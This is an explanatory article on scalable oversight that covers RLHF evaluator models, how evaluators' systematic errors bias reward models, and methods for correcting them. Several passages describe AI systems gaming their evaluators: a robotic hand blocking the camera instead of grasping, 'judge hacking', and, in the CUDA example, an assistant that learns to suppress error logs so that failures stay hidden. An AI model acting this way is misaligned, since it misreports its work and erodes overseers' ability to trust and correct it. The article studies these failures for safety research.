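# Scalable Oversight with Models of Human Evaluators' Errors and Biases

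## What human evaluators get wrong and why it matters for training AI

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. It is needed because of how developers train these systems. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn most of what they know from huge amounts of text, but much of their usable behaviour comes from a later stage, in which human evaluators compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Some of the evaluators' mistakes cancel out over enough judgements, but others recur in the same direction on the same kind of question. Training that rewards approval then also rewards the kinds of answers that evaluators approve by mistake.

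Researchers have tried to describe those mistakes mathematically to correct for them. They have also tried to design oversight that gives the right result despite them. Both efforts start from how a person's choice becomes a training signal.

### From comparisons to a training target

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. These follow pretraining, which produces a base model that can already generate text.

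1. The developer samples outputs from the base model and asks evaluators about them. For a chatbot this usually means showing two conversations and recording which one the evaluator prefers. In the survey's notation the feedback is y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x the example and ε random noise.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a learned function that takes in an output and returns a score. Fitting means adjusting the function until its scores predict the evaluators' recorded choices as closely as possible.
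3. The developer adjusts the AI system itself so that its outputs earn high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the base model.

In practice developers repeat the steps or run them at the same time. The method is attractive because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and far easier than to write down a rule for what makes answers good. But in the third step the AI system learns from the reward model's predictions of what evaluators would say. The reward model can score far more outputs than any group of people could read, and all its scores will reflect the evaluators' habits of judgement, good and bad.

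### The standard evaluator model

A choice between two answers is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, developers need an evaluator model, a mathematical description of how judgements arise from what the evaluator values, knows and believes. The standard one is a single formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, meaning how good each one really is by the evaluator's own standards. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and it converts zero into one half. The reliability parameter β measures how closely choices follow the true preference. If β is zero, the evaluator chooses at random. As β grows, the evaluator gets closer to picking the better answer every time. When the rewards differ by 1, the evaluator picks the better answer 73% of the time if β is 1 and 95%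 of the time if β is 3. When they differ by only 0.1, those figures fall to about 52% and 57%.

Statisticians call the formula the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. AI researchers often call it the Boltzmann-rational model, after Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for the energy states of a gas. If the evaluator chooses each answer with a probability proportional to e^(βr), as in Boltzmann's formula, the chance of choosing A over B equals the expression above.

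To fit a reward model with it, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Most developers use the same β for every evaluator, though they can weight feedback by giving each evaluator a different one.

The formula assumes that evaluators err most often when two answers are nearly equal and rarely when one is much better. It also assumes that mistakes are independent of each other and that, as long as β is above zero, the evaluator picks the better answer more than half the time. It therefore cannot represent someone who consistently prefers the worse answer. If the data include such a person's choices, the fitting procedure will treat the error as a preference and give the worse answer the higher reward. This is a case of misspecification, a difference between the developer's assumed model of the evaluator and how the evaluator actually judges.

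### Random and systematic error

Suppose that 101 people independently judge which of two answers is correct, and that each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, about 61 of them will vote for the correct answer. The majority is wrong only if that number drops to 50 or below, which is about two standard deviations under the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. Each person is not much better than a coin toss, but their errors are random, so pooling their votes removes nearly all of the error.

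Now suppose that each person has a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because the wrong answer appeals to a common misconception. By the same arithmetic, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Hiring more people lowers the chance of a correct majority further, to below one in a billion with 1,001 evaluators. This is systematic error, and collecting more data, the usual remedy for noise, strengthens the wrong conclusion.

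In the formula, a 60% chance of choosing the correct answer corresponds to a value of about +0.4 for β(r_A − r_B), and a 40% chance to about −0.4. A reward model fitted to the first group's votes will therefore score the correct answer higher, and one fitted to the second group's votes will score the wrong answer higher by the same margin. The developer cannot tell from the vote counts alone which group voted, because a 60–40 split for B could mean that B is better or merely that it is more appealing.

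The example also assumes that evaluators err independently, which real ones often do not. Casper and colleagues point out that mistakes can be correlated across annotators. For instance, when asked to pick text that satisfies certain constraints, many annotators tend to pick evasive answers that say little. If all 101 evaluators shared the same misconception, their votes would carry no more information than one. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accordingly treats it as an open question whether pooling raters, or weighting them by their stated confidence, would improve alignment at all.

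### Where the errors come from

Casper and colleagues group the problems with human feedback under four headings: evaluators who pursue the wrong goals, the difficulty of oversight, the quality of the data, and the form of the feedback. They label each problem "tractable" if better practice within RLHF could address it, or "fundamental" if overcoming it would require a different method.

The first heading includes whom developers hire, what opinions those people hold and whether one of them might sabotage the data. The survey reports that OpenAI selects evaluators for their agreement with its own researchers, which biases the feedback from the start. The data can also fall short because developers have limited money and must choose between careful judgements of long conversations and a larger number of quick ones. The second heading matters most for scalable oversight because it concerns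 evaluators who want to give the right answer and fail.

Evaluators fail partly because they lack knowledge. The survey by Casper and colleagues cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. It also cites a study in which people overlooked security holes in code from AI assistants. Casper and colleagues class this problem as fundamental and expect it to grow with superhuman systems, because people's errors in judging them are very hard to model.

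Evaluators also make mistakes for a more ordinary reason, which is that their time and attention are limited. Companies often pay them per example, which encourages rushing, and some evaluators now use a chatbot to do the work, which defeats the purpose of asking a person. The survey classifies these problems as tractable.

Evaluators may also see only part of what the AI system did. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched two-dimensional images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping it, because the two actions looked the same from the evaluators' angle. Similarly, AISI notes that a person who approves a program after reading the code may have no idea whether it will run.

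The last source is cognitive bias. AISI's list includes idiosyncratic prior beliefs, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, and Casper and colleagues add common misconceptions and false memories. People also tend to rate confident-sounding answers higher, which matters especially for language models because those trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong. The survey lists people's susceptibility to being misled as another fundamental problem.

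The survey acknowledges that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is less sharp than the labels suggest. An evaluator who has every relevant file but only ten minutes in practice has a partial view. As AI systems produce longer and more difficult work, it becomes hard to distinguish lack of time from lack of knowledge.

### Why training drifts towards the errors

Training pushes the system towards outputs that evaluators overrate, so their mistakes do more harm than a fixed rate of error would. A reward model is trained to predict evaluators' judgements. With enough data, random errors average out, but the model learns systematic errors because they are predictable, and a more accurate model reproduces them more faithfully. The score it gives an output is roughly the output's true quality plus the evaluators' systematic error about it. The third step of RLHF then searches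 for outputs with high scores, regardless of which part of the sum makes them high.

Suppose each answer in a large set of candidates gets a score equal to its true quality plus a systematic error, and the two vary independently along bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the top-scoring answer's lead over the typical candidate comes from quality and half from error. If the errors spread twice as widely as quality does, error accounts for four fifths of the lead. In this simple case, the chosen answer is still better than average, but by much less than its score implies. The problem is worse when impressing the evaluator is easier than doing the task. The robotic hand, for example, only had to block the evaluator's view and did not need to grasp anything.

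Researchers call it judge hacking when a trained system wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because outputs that happen to exploit an error score higher and training makes them more common. The penalty for straying from the base model slows this process, but it applies to improvements too. The capability gap, the difference in ability between the system and its overseer, matters because a more capable system can produce a wider range of outputs, including more that the overseer would misjudge.

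### A case from mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that many experts could not readily check. An unreleased model had largely written the manuscripts, which were grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the proofs without a Lean version could contain errors.

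OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, along with a construction that two other papers used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

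Finding those errors is slow. Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of 38 of the families, that some of the manuscripts run to 170 or 200 pages and that none had been peer reviewed at the time of writing. Expertise in the subject does not always help. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out.

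Suppose a developer paid mathematicians to compare pairs of such manuscripts and choose the better one. Few could follow both arguments to the end in the time available. The rest would have to judge by clear writing, sensible citations and an air of competence, all of which a system can improve without improving the proof. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI's model acquired its errors through training on such comparisons, and human mathematicians make sign errors too. But the case shows that AI systems already produce work on which a quick expert judgement is unreliable.

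Extra reviewers, whether human or AI, help only if they have different blind spots. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof that one model had repaired after a first error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding system, found nothing wrong. OSVerify, a separate AI refereeing tool, then found a mistake that broke the proof. It also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived correction. These are selected cases and do not give an error rate, but they are consistent with reviewers sharing errors.

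Mathematical work is also unusually easy to check, because a computer can verify a proof once somebody has translated it into a formal language such as Lean. But people still have to check that the translation matches the original proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, but not the one in the paper. Legal strategies and research plans have no equivalent of Lean.

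### What scalable oversight adds

In basic RLHF, the evaluator judges the finished work. Scalable oversight methods try to break that judgement down into easier ones that people can make reliably, often with help from other AI systems. AISI gives two examples: an AI assistant that advises the evaluator, and a contest between strong models whose outcome the evaluator judges.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who could never find a flaw alone can still recognise it once an opponent points it out, and theorists have proved versions of this claim under assumptions about how the judge errs. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy because consultancy shows how well the judge does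 with an expert advocate and no opponent.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this can work when the judge's errors are systematic. Some think a good enough evaluator model would let developers estimate the errors and correct for them. Others think nobody needs to know the errors in such detail if the rules of the game let honest answers win despite them. Sceptics expect both approaches to fail against a superhuman system, which could exploit errors missing from the evaluator model and weaknesses the game's designers didn't anticipate.

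## Weighting feedback by how reliable the evaluator is

The simplest way to deal with unreliable evaluators is to keep their feedback but give some of it less weight. In the standard formula, this means letting the reliability parameter β vary between evaluators or questions.

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan proposed a correction of this kind for language models in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024). They note that reward models often put too much weight on an answer's length or its agreement with the user and too little on its factual accuracy, and they attribute much of this to unreliable feedback. Their method adjusts the Bradley-Terry model to account for how closely an evaluator's feedback is likely to match that person's true preferences. They tested it with evaluators who were likely to be unreliable, and the resulting preference models gave more weight to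 factuality than those produced by existing methods.

### What weighting can change

Suppose that 60% of evaluators prefer answer A to answer B. If β is 1, the formula gives a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in A's favour. If the developer knows that these questions are hard to judge and sets β to 0.25, the difference grows to 1.62. The difference is larger for less reliable evaluators because people who are close to guessing will only reach 60% agreement if one answer is much better than the other. A has the higher reward in both cases, because a positive β changes the size of the difference but not its sign.

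The size of β matters because answers differ in more than one way. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 2 points more than an incorrect one, and that a pleasant tone is worth 1 point. Evaluators notice tone easily, so β is 1 for tone and they choose the more pleasant of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time. They struggle to check facts, so β is 0.25 for facts and they choose the correct answer only 62% of the time. A developer who assumes that β is 1 for both will infer that tone is worth 1 point and correctness only 0.5. The reward model will then score a pleasant but incorrect answer higher than a blunt but correct one, even though evaluators favored the better answer more often than not on each feature. With the right values of β, the developer would infer that correctness is worth 2 points. This may be why accounting for reliability raises the weight that a preference model gives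 to factuality.

Weighting also matters when evaluators disagree. If each evaluator compares the same two answers once, the answer whose supporters have the larger total β gets the higher reward. When everyone has the same β, this is a majority vote. But if three hurried evaluators with a β of 0.25 choose A and one specialist with a β of 1 chooses B, the totals are 0.75 and 1, so B gets the higher reward.

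### Evaluators with different expertise

The specialist in that example may be no better than the others on a different topic. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) therefore let β depend on the question as well as the evaluator. They created four simulated evaluators, each most reliable near the centre of its own area of expertise and less reliable further away. They then used these evaluators' feedback to train agents in simulation to balance a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged figure walk. They trained the agents with PEBBLE, an RLHF method for control tasks like these.

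When PEBBLE picked an evaluator at random for each comparison, the walking figure scored 259 on average. When it always picked the evaluator with the highest β for that comparison, the average rose to 890. The average score on the pole task also rose, from 396 to 756, but those scores varied widely across only five runs, so the walking result is more convincing.

Choosing the best evaluator doesn't help if nobody is competent to judge the comparison. Some pairs of clips fell outside all four areas of expertise, so the researchers also tried showing evaluators pairs of similar clips. This raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the pole score to 580, possibly because many of these pairs gave the reward model little new information. Mixing them with pairs the reward model was uncertain about produced scores of 939 for walking and 794 for the pole task.

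The main limitation is that Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the algorithm the true value of β for every evaluator and every comparison, which they acknowledge is impossible with real people. Their results show how much a developer could gain by knowing which evaluators are reliable on which comparisons, but not how to learn this.

### Estimating reliability from the feedback

Statisticians have worked for decades on estimating how reliable evaluators are. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces the idea to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates annotators' reliability from repeated labels of the same items. Many companies measure reliability more directly by giving workers some test questions with known answers, but such questions cost money, and for some tasks they don't exist.

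Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the rewards and each worker's β together, without test questions. They let β run from −1 to 1, where a negative value describes a worker who tends to choose the worse answer. The algorithm starts with a guess and then alternates between two steps:

1. It holds the rewards fixed and gives a higher β to workers whose choices agree with them.
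2. It holds the β values fixed and recalculates the rewards, giving more influence to the workers it now trusts.

Each round fits the data at least as well as the one before, though the algorithm can settle on a suboptimal solution. In tests on real and synthetic data, it did better than several existing methods and was robust to large numbers of workers who answered randomly or adversarially.

A negative β reverses an evaluator's verdict. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this when training simulated robots. Their method learns to follow the judgements of reliable experts, ignore those of experts who guess, and invert those of experts who are consistently wrong. Inverting makes use of feedback that other methods would throw away.

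If every reward and every β changes sign, the formula predicts the same choices, so the data cannot show whether most experts are right and a few are wrong, or the other way round. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. Their method starts with all rewards at zero and treats all experts as equally reliable, so the larger group determines the sign of the rewards. When the assumption held, the method found the correct sign in about 99% of their synthetic settings.

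That assumption is reasonable when a few evaluators in a crowd sabotage their answers, but much less safe when errors are systematic. If most evaluators share a misconception, the method will treat their view as the truth and may learn to invert the judgements of the few who know better.

A single reliability score per evaluator is also too crude for someone who is usually right but wrong about a particular kind of question. To allow for this when training language models, Xu, Ye and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model with a probability that outside factors flipped the evaluator's choice, which can vary between comparisons.

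### Adding a term for the bias

If the developer knows what misleads evaluators, the formula can include it directly:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B) + b(x_A − x_B))

Here x is a feature of the answer that should not affect the verdict, such as its length, and b is how strongly that feature sways the evaluator.

Suppose 55% of evaluators prefer the longer of two answers. With β at 1 and no bias term, the longer answer gets a reward 0.20 higher than the shorter one. Now suppose the extra length makes the bias term in the exponent, b(x_A − x_B), equal to 1.0. The reward difference becomes 0.20 − 1.0, or −0.80. So the shorter answer is better, and if the two had been equally long, only about 31% of evaluators would have chosen the answer that was originally longer.

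Adding the bias term reversed the verdict even though the evaluators' judgements stayed the same. It could also reverse a correct verdict. The longer answer stays ahead only if the effect of its length is less than 0.20, and the size of that effect can't be determined from the 55% figure alone. Whether developers can learn it from evaluators' judgements is a separate and harder question.

Researchers have already built models with such terms. Shejole and colleagues describe BARP, a 2024 model in which each evaluator may favour or disfavour an item's group. In another model, FactorBT (2019), a worker's judgement depends partly on quality and partly on irrelevant features such as an item's position on the screen. Both require the developer to name the suspect feature in advance.

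### Sensitivity and response bias

To decide on a correction, a developer needs to know what kind of mistakes a judge makes, which an accuracy score doesn't show. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, replaces that score with two numbers.

Suppose that a judge reads a mixture of true and false claims and accepts or rejects each one. The hit rate H is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and the false alarm rate F is the share of false claims that the judge accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

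- Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F). It measures how well the judge can tell true claims from false ones, and it is zero for a judge who can't.
- Response bias is c = −½(z(H) + z(F)). It is negative for a judge who leans towards accepting claims and positive for one who leans towards rejecting them.

Two hypothetical judges each see 100 true claims and 100 false ones. The first accepts 84 of the true claims and 50 of the false ones, which gives a d′ of 0.99 and a c of −0.50. The second accepts 69 true claims and 31 false ones, which gives the same d′ and a c of zero. Their accuracy is also similar, at 67% and 69%. But a system would get half of its false claims past the first judge and under a third past the second.

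These two problems need different remedies. The developer can ask the first judge to demand stronger evidence before accepting a claim, or can give that judge's acceptances less weight. Neither step would improve d′. The judge needs more knowledge, more time or better help to do that.

Averages can also hide a systematic error. On a topic where misconceptions are common, a judge might accept 40% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. The judge's d′ for that topic would be −0.51, which is worse than guessing, even if the overall d′ looks respectable. Developers therefore have to calculate d′ separately for each kind of question, using claims of that kind whose truth they already know.

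### Regression models of graders

Signal detection theory treats a judge's bias as a general lean towards yes or no. Real biases often depend on features of the answer, and a regression can estimate several such biases at once. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed a framework for this at AISI in *Skewed Score*. They designed it mainly for autograders, language models that grade other models' output, but it can also include human graders.

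Suppose graders compare answers from several AI systems in pairs. The framework models the log-odds that a grader prefers the first answer (the quantity inside σ in the formulas above) as a sum of effects. One effect depends on which two systems are being compared, and another is the grader's general tendency to favour whichever answer comes first. A third is the difference in length between the answers, multiplied by that grader's sensitivity to length. Fitting the model estimates how much each effect contributes.

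The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, with probabilities, not just a single best guess. This is useful when a grader has judged only a few answers. The framework can also assume that graders of the same type are similar, so data about one improves the estimates for the rest.

The researchers also use the regression to separate random from systematic disagreement. In one example, human and AI graders disagreed so much that a standard measure of agreement was below zero. The regression showed that the human graders consistently gave higher scores than the AI graders. When the researchers removed each grader's estimated leniency, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from graders' different standards rather than noise.

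All of the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data. They show that the method can recover biases when the data follow the assumed pattern, but they give little evidence of how large those biases are in real graders. Dubois and colleagues also treat human scores as a form of ground truth when they compare AI graders with people, so the comparison would not reveal a bias that both share.

One author suggested in 2025 that similar measurements could protect the judge of a debate. Two AI systems would argue as usual, but one would be trained on data from psychology experiments to exploit people's biases. A third model, trained on the same data, would give each claim a risk score. Claims that scored above a threshold would be withheld from the judge or shown with a warning. The judge would rate the truth of each claim and their confidence in that rating, so researchers could calculate d′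 for each claim.

This proposal is untested. The author acknowledges that a model that predicts people's answers in psychology experiments may not recognise manipulation in a long argument. The model could also wrongly flag a sound but forcefully worded claim as manipulative, and withholding that claim could make the honest side lose the debate.

### Combining human and AI ratings

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, a developer can also improve the feedback by choosing which of them judges what. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested two ways of doing this at Google DeepMind. In confidence-based routing, which they call hybridization, an AI rater judges the cases where its confidence is high, and people judge the rest. In rater assistance, people judge with help from an AI system.

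The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers had 1,918 sentences with trusted labels from high-quality human raters. Their AI rater searched the web for evidence and then gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. The researchers took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

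The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people recruited online and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine forms of assistance on the difficult sentences. Most did not significantly improve accuracy. When people saw the AI rater's verdict and reasoning, they did better on the sentences it had judged correctly and worse on those it had misjudged. Showing only the search results and selected quotations worked better. It raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI rater had judged correctly and did not measurably lower it on the others. In a further round with more ratings per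 sentence, combining this kind of assistance with routing brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

The researchers also showed people two opposing AI arguments, as in a short debate. This kept people from trusting the AI too much but didn't make them more accurate. It was not a strong test, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides and the raters had about twice as much text to read as in any other condition.

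In a later round, practice had raised unassisted accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the 91.3% figure, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, which tends to overstate a method's performance. Routing still helped in the later round, when it reached 90.3% without assistance.

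The method also depends on the AI rater being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. This was roughly true here, and the researchers could check it because they had trusted labels. They expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI systems improve.

For questions about values, it is less clear what a trusted label would be. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people prefer. A commenter on a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues objected that people's answers change with context and framing, and that a capable enough AI could predict what a committee of people would decide without convening one. Bridgers replied that someone would still have to use human judgement to check the prediction.

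## Modelling what the evaluator believes the AI did

The corrections described so far treat an evaluator's score as a score of the answer itself, and either change how much it counts or subtract a bias from it. A more ambitious correction treats the score as a judgment of what the evaluator believes the AI did. When evaluators praised the robotic hand that had only blocked their view, they believed that it had grasped the object. Their belief was wrong, but their praise was still good evidence of what they wanted. A developer who knew what they believed could credit the praise to grasping and train the hand to do that.

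This requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs as well as their preferences. Researchers first developed such a model for evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does, then extended it to evaluators who may see everything but misunderstand it.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies RLHF when the AI system has information that the evaluator lacks. For example, ChatGPT may read several web pages before answering, and the user who rates the answer never sees them.

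Let s be everything that happened during a task, and let G(s) be its return, meaning how good it really was by the evaluator's standards. The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file. They consider the sequences of events that could have produced o and give each one a probability, B(s | o). The value they see in o is the average return of those sequences, weighted by their probabilities:

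(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all s

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators compare these averages in the standard Boltzmann-rational way. They accept that real people don't, but expect their feedback to cause problems that are at least as bad.

A developer who runs ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. The reward model therefore learns how good each s looked to the evaluator, which Lang and colleagues write as G_obs(s), instead of how good it was. Training the AI with that reward model favours whatever looks best to the evaluator.

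### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The gap between appearance and reality can go either way, so Lang and colleagues define two errors:

- The overestimation error is max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), the amount by which s looks better than it is.
- The underestimation error is max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)), the amount by which s looks worse than it is.

They then compare the trained system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with the policy that has the highest true return. The trained policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and looks better to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy but also a lower true return.

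Overjustification gives the evaluator a more accurate picture of what the AI did, but it is a failure because the AI does the task less well in order to provide that picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. If the student describes last week's work for the full hour, the advisor learns more about it but the project suffers.

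Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF produces at least one of these failures under the following conditions:

1. The same events always produce the same observation.
2. Training succeeds completely, with unlimited data, and finds a policy that looks best to the evaluator.
3. That policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average of G_obs minus the average of G equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The trained policy looks better than the truly best one but performs worse, so this difference must be larger for the trained policy. That can only happen if its overestimation error is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which is overjustification.

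The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It would not apply to an evaluator who knew the system's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, because their estimates would be right on average. Lang and colleagues regard such an evaluator as unrealistic.

### A hidden installation failure

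In one of their examples, an AI assistant has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only the log. After installing the drivers, the assistant can skip CUDA, install it with normal logging, or install it with an extra instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator believes with probability p that the installation failed and the assistant hid the failure, and with probability 1 − p that the assistant never tried to install it.

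Skipping CUDA is worth 0 points and a visible failure is worth −5. A hidden failure is worse, so suppose it is worth −6. When a log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator believes with probability p that it hides a failure, so the log looks worth −6p. This is better than −5 whenever p is below about 83%, so even an evaluator who is 80% sure that the log hides a failure will give feedback that teaches the assistant to hide failures. If p is 50%, each hidden failure looks worth −3 but is really worth −6, which is deceptive inflation.

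A more suspicious evaluator causes the opposite problem, overjustification. Suppose that p is 90% and that the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to skip it. Skipping leaves no mention of CUDA in the log, which this evaluator values at −5.4. The evaluator rates a visible failure higher, so the assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

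Lang and colleagues also trained simulated assistants on this task with different values of p and different penalties for hiding. The assistants switched from suppressing errors to logging normally at exactly the values the formula predicted.

### Correcting for known beliefs

A developer who knows B can do better than ordinary RLHF by looking for returns G whose averages, B·G, explain the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator in four settings, two based on the CUDA task and two on a similar task in which the assistant installs Python and the NumPy add-on. The version of RLHF that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three settings, while ordinary RLHF found it in none.

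It failed in the fourth because knowing what the evaluator believes isn't always enough to infer what they value. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only the average value of those two cases, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. A return function could assign a very high value to success with error messages suppressed, offset it with a low value for success without suppression, and still fit every choice. Training on that function would reward the assistant for hiding errors even though the belief model was correct. The same ambiguity existed in one of the three successful settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

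They prove that unlimited choices determine the returns up to an added constant and an element of ker B ∩ im Γ. The set ker B contains the changes to the returns that leave every average B·G the same, and im Γ contains the returns that can arise from adding up rewards for individual states. If only the zero function is in both sets, the choices determine the returns up to the constant, and small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns.

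The larger difficulty is that B contains a probability for every possible history given every possible observation, and nobody forms beliefs like that about a complicated task. Lang and colleagues suggest that it would be more realistic to model what people expect about the features of the situation that matter to them.

### From histories to features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) builds its theory on features, which are general properties of what the AI system did, such as whether its code is valid or contains a security hole. This lets the theory cover evaluators who lack understanding as well as those who lack information. For example, a person can read every line of a mathematical proof and still be wrong about the feature "correct".

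Their human belief model has four parts:

- Ω is the set of features that the evaluator cares about.
- λ maps a trajectory ξ, the complete record of what the system did, to the true strength of each feature.
- ε maps an observation o to the strength of each feature that the evaluator believes is present.
- V is the set of allowed reward vectors. A reward vector R lists how much the evaluator likes or dislikes each feature, and V expresses what the developer knows about R in advance.

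The true return and the evaluator's score are both weighted sums that use the same R:

- True return: G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R
- Evaluator's score: G_O(o) = ε(o) · R

The dot means multiplying each feature's strength by its value in R and adding up the results. In the basic theory, the developer knows all four parts of the model and the evaluator's exact scores, but not R. They work out R from the scores, then apply it to the true features.

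Under this approach, the evaluator supplies only the values, and the developer must supply a way to find out what really happened. It is useful only if the belief model is easier to obtain than the return itself. A model with the single feature "goodness" would satisfy both equations, but the developer would need to know how good every trajectory was before using it.

### A clean log with an error behind it

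Suppose an evaluator cares about two features, "task done" and "errors left". They see a clean log and believe the features are (1, 0), meaning that the system did the task and left no errors, so they give the system a score of 10. In fact the system did the task but left an error that the log doesn't show, so the true features are (1, 1).

Ordinary RLHF would record a return of 10 for this run. Under the belief model, the score of 10 is for (1, 0), so "task done" must be worth 10. The value of "errors left", x, is still unknown because the evaluator has never scored anything that they believed contained an error. The true return of the run is 10 + x, and the scores are consistent with an x of either −100 or +100.

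Now the evaluator sees a second log, from a run that failed to do the task and left a visible error. They believe the features are (0, 1) and give it −6, so x is −6. The true return of the run with the clean log is therefore 10 − 6, or 4.

The evaluator misread the clean log, never found out about the hidden error, and left their score at 10. The developer could correct the return because the evaluator had recognised an error elsewhere and the developer had another way to tell that the clean log concealed one. The belief model provides neither of these. If the developer's tools also fail to detect the error, the return stays at 10.

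### Ambiguity

Lang and Forré generalise this with linear algebra. Let E be the matrix whose rows are the believed features ε(o), one for each observation, and let Λ be the matrix whose rows are the true features λ(ξ). The evaluator's scores are then ER and the true returns are ΛR.

The kernel of E, written ker E, is the set of reward vectors that E turns into zero. Adding one of these vectors to R changes none of the evaluator's scores, so the feedback can't rule it out. It may still change the true returns. Lang and Forré prove that the set of all such changes, which they call the ambiguity, is

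Λ(ker E ∩ V)

The developer considers every change to the reward vector that prior knowledge allows and that would not change the evaluator's scores, then works out how each would change the true returns. With only the clean log, ker E contains every vector of the form (0, t). For a run with true features (1, 1), adding such a vector changes the return by t, which can be any number. After the second log, ker E contains only (0, 0), so the ambiguity disappears.

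The formula doesn't contain the evaluator's scores or the true R. A developer with a belief model could therefore calculate the ambiguity before collecting any feedback and choose observations that would remove it.

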